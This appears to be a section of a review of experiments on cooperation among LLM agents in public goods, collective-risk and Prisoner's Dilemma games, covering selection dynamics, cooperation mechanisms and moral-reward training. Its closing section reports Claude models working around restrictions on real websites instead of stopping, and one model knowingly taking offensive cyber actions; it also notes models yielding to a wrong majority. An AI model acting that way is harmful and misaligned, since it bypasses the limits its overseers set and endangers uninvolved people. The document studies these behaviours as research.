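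If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, the group just reaches it and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes and the risk is 10%, each player keeps 36 on average, so the group does better by ignoring the target. At a 90% risk, each would keep only 4 on average, so reaching the target is better. The two plans are equally good at a 50% risk. At zero risk, contributing reduces the contributor's savings and protects nobody, so even an agent with a large social weight has no reason to contribute.

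Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. Under the original instructions, which did not state a goal, four of the five contributed close to 20 units at every positive risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more. In another condition, the instructions used neutral wording and added that only the player's own payoff mattered. The average contributions in groups of six copies were:

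| Model | Zero risk, original instructions | Zero risk, own payoff stated as the goal | 10% risk, same goal | 90% risk, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

All five models contributed at zero risk when they had no stated goal, but only Grok still did when given one. Removing words such as "disaster" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target made little difference on its own. Strong caution could explain why a model contributes at a 10% risk, but not at zero risk. This cooperation is not social rationality under any of the 1990s definitions, because it doesn't depend on whether a contribution benefits anyone.

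Poor arithmetic does not fully explain it either. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether they would earn more on average by contributing a fair share and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but in the game they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

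An agent's fixed contribution habit can also make its group miss the target. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of six Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but they contributed exactly 120 units, leaving no margin. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Grok tended to contribute more than its share, which helped many mixed groups reach the target but left Grok with less for itself. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units.

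### Larger groups and larger populations

Whether such habits last depends on how owners respond when they see other agents earning more. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy more successful ones. In a population of six, all the agents play in the same game and whoever contributes less than the others always earns more, so copying favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the simulation chose models at random.

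In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. An agent whose low contribution makes its group miss the target may earn more than its partners, but less than agents in groups that succeed. A larger population therefore helped cooperation, as long as the groups stayed small.

Larger groups had the opposite effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies for three games and then write them as programs. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The models wrote 9,216 programs, which could play in large groups without further calls to the models.

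In the public goods game, each contribution was doubled and everyone shared the result. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common-pool game, agents harvested a resource that regrew fully if all showed restraint but disappeared permanently if all took the maximum in the first round. Agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not identify free riders.

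Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared their results and sometimes copied the model and attitude of a more successful user. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
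|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Groups of four had higher welfare in every game, but collective users remained common in only two. In the collective-risk game, programs with a collective attitude contributed even when enough others already had, which let selfish programs earn more.

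Group size matters partly because a contributor to a public good gets back half of its contribution in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of users who choose the collective attitude, and its success may then attract imitators. If half of all users choose that attitude, the chance of such a group forming at random is one in sixteen with four members and practically zero with 64.

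Programs with the same attitude also performed differently depending on the model. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini's selfish programs still achieved good welfare, while groups of GPT's selfish programs came close to the worst possible result. But in the common-pool game, even groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective programs reached only 50% of the possible welfare.

These simulations show what could happen if users choose agents' attitudes based on results. They cannot show how selfish a model is without instructions, because Willis and colleagues chose the attitudes. Real users may care about more than payoffs, and real agents may be able to communicate or recognise one another.

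### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* tests whether mechanisms that change a game can produce cooperation even among agents that maximise their own points. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, it uses a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Six models played these games in every combination under four kinds of mechanism.

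**Repetition.** After each round, the same players meet again with a probability of 80%, so they play five rounds on average. Suppose a robot's partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the robot defects, and then always defects. The robot expects 5 × 2 = 10 points from always cooperating and 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 from always defecting.

**Reputation.** Players change partners after every round but see how each new partner behaved in earlier rounds. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

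**Mediation.** A player can delegate its choice to a program. For example, the program could cooperate on behalf of both robots if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a robot that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, a robot then gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If its partner defects, the robot gets 1 either way. The models proposed such programs and voted on which to use.

**Contracts.** The models proposed contracts with payments like those in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, and again voted on them. The winning contract took effect only if the players accepted it.

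The table below combines all four games. A score of 0 is what the players get if all defect, and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after 1,000 simulated steps in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.32 | – |
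| Reputation, with earlier partners' actions | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, but results varied by model. With mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. With contracts, the two Gemini versions scored above 1, which is possible because contracts move points between players. Claude scored only 0.56 with contracts, and CoopEval describes it as sometimes "overly nice". With repetition, the six models' scores were closer together, between 0.50 and 0.65.

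Reputation worked less well than expected. In theory, the version of reputation that gives agents more information can sustain full cooperation, but the models did worse with it. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This matters for open systems, where agents constantly meet strangers and may have little besides reputation to judge them by.

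Selection helped cooperation here but destroyed it in Willis and colleagues' large groups. Once a mechanism makes cooperation profitable, models that fail to use the mechanism earn less and become rarer. But universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the improvement was not inevitable.

Even one-word messages can sometimes increase cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four agents send one word each before a *Stag Hunt*, a game in which hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but hunting one alone fails. Cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3%. A message can help without a contract because agents in a Stag Hunt, unlike those in a Prisoner's Dilemma, do best by keeping their word if they expect the others to keep theirs.

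### What the experimenter supplies

Anagnou and Salge object to such experiments, as they do to the one on naming conventions, because the experimenter supplies both the structure of the agents' world and their goals. Agents doing real work may have no score to guide them. For example, a firm may ask its purchasing agent for a good price, while the agent also tries to help the seller's agent. Neither aim is scored, so the agent's training largely determines how it balances them.

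Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not telling models what to maximise. But they began their prompt by announcing a public goods game and then explained the payoffs. Anagnou and Salge think a model is likely to recognise this game from its training data. It may then reproduce descriptions in that data of how people or economists' rational agents play.

Anagnou and Salge accept that laboratory experiments on people also specify payoffs, but argue that researchers already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about the equivalent for models. They use *emulated stake* to mean something a model acts as if it cared about because of its training, whether or not its instructions mention it.

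Different models often behave differently even when the payoffs are the same. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of a model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. The more successful half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. Both models had the same instructions and selection rule, so the difference must have come partly from the models themselves.

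Researchers can make a game harder for a model to recognise by changing its wording. Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the game as a story. Neither change altered the main pattern, but a model may still recognise a game's structure without the familiar words.

Tests are more informative when the payoffs favour one action and the model takes another. At zero risk, the payoffs in Huynh and colleagues' game give no reason to contribute, so the models' contributions must have another cause. Comparing the same game with and without a stated goal shows how easily an instruction overrides this tendency to contribute. Anagnou and Salge recommend a similar comparison, between explicit payoffs and instructions that leave the model to decide what matters. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of a selfish goal and no goal of helping the group,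 so they cannot tell whether the models responded to having a goal at all or to having a selfish one.

Anagnou and Salge also suggest comparing a model before and after the training that makes it helpful, to find out which stage produced a tendency. Such a comparison has already been informative in a related case. Models often abandoned a correct answer to agree with simulated participants who unanimously gave a wrong one, and further training to follow instructions reduced this. A third suggestion is to replay events from the logs of working agents, after cutting the channels through which the agents affect one another, to see whether the behaviour persists. The favours that coding agents did each other without a shared reward are already close to the kind of evidence Anagnou and Salge want.

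Adding a moral context does not make models reliably cooperative. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games in situations where the right action was explicit but lowered the agent's payoff. The models often failed to take that action. Any concern for others they had acquired from human text was therefore too weak to override the payoffs consistently.

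### Training the motive in

Developers can try to strengthen that concern by further training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 2 on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation brought each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 0. The prompt called the actions "action1" and "action2" and asked for the highest possible score, but the training reward could differ from that score:

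- The *selfish* reward was the model's own points.
- The *utilitarian* reward was both players' points added together.
- The *deontological* reward, named after ethics based on duties, was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- A *mixed* reward combined the model's own points with that penalty.

Under the utilitarian reward, an agent earns 2 points more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does. It earns 6 instead of 4 if the partner cooperates, and 4 instead of 2 if the partner defects. The deontological reward favours neither action after the partner has defected.

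Tennant and colleagues trained a language model on different rewards, and it learned to act according to each one. When trained on the selfish reward, it learned to defect, and later training on a moral reward partly reversed this. They then tested the trained models on four other games, using new names for the actions. Models trained on the deontological reward still almost never defected against a cooperator.

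Models with the utilitarian reward cooperated in every game, even in one where defecting would have produced a higher total. They had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, much like the models in Huynh and colleagues' game, which contributed their usual share whether or not it helped. Another test suggests that the learning was shallow. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, because they had learned the original meanings in training and could not adjust. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that even the new games were too similar to the training game to show that a moral principle had carried over.

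*Pedagogical Games* reports that training can carry over further. A model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, not two-player games, and when the games' difficulty suited its ability. The use of a two-player game may partly explain the limited transfer in Tennant and colleagues' experiment. However, Madmoun and Lahlou found that practice on a series of increasingly complex games lowered agents' payoffs in a public goods game with punishment by 27.4%.

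A designer can also train a model on examples of the desired choices. In the 2025 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues calculated the best strategies for a selfish agent and for homo moralis, whose utility depends partly on what would happen if others acted as it does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves before the other. With this method, a designer can state the intended preferences as a formula, but the model still has to generalize from the examples to other situations.

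Training can also remove cooperation that a model already has. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train pairs of models, each on its own reward. The models played two games about dividing items and a Prisoner's Dilemma that was not named and whose actions were labelled A and B. In all three games, models that had started out cooperative became greedy. Training each agent to pursue its own objective was enough to cause this, even if no developer intended it.

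Training every agent on the sum of rewards would push them towards cooperation, but an agent that always cooperates invites exploitation. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average play. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Leaving out the discount for older rounds, Advantage Alignment instead uses

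own advantage now + β × (partner's advantage now) × (sum of own past advantages)

where β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 1 and an action lowers the agent's own advantage by 1 but raises the partner's by 2. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the action scores −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so training reinforces it. If they add up to −1, it scores −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The agent in effect has a positive social weight when its dealings with a partner have gone well, and a negative one when they have gone badly.

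Agents trained this way earned higher joint payoffs in all three games, and a greedy agent trained against them could not exploit them. Greedy agents did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training. Training requires access to both agents' rewards, but running the finished agent does not. All three games had only two players, so punishing a greedy partner never harmed anyone else. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider.

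### Outside games

Agents doing real work seldom have a payoff table or a clearly identified partner. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In an earlier assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described harmful actions by models that were trying to solve the exercises they had been set. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with other agents. Some copies tried to stop the task. But in a replay that made it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. These cases differ from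 defection in a social dilemma because the models were pursuing an assigned task rather than a payoff of their own, and the people at risk were not taking part. A model could therefore cooperate in every game described here and still act this way.
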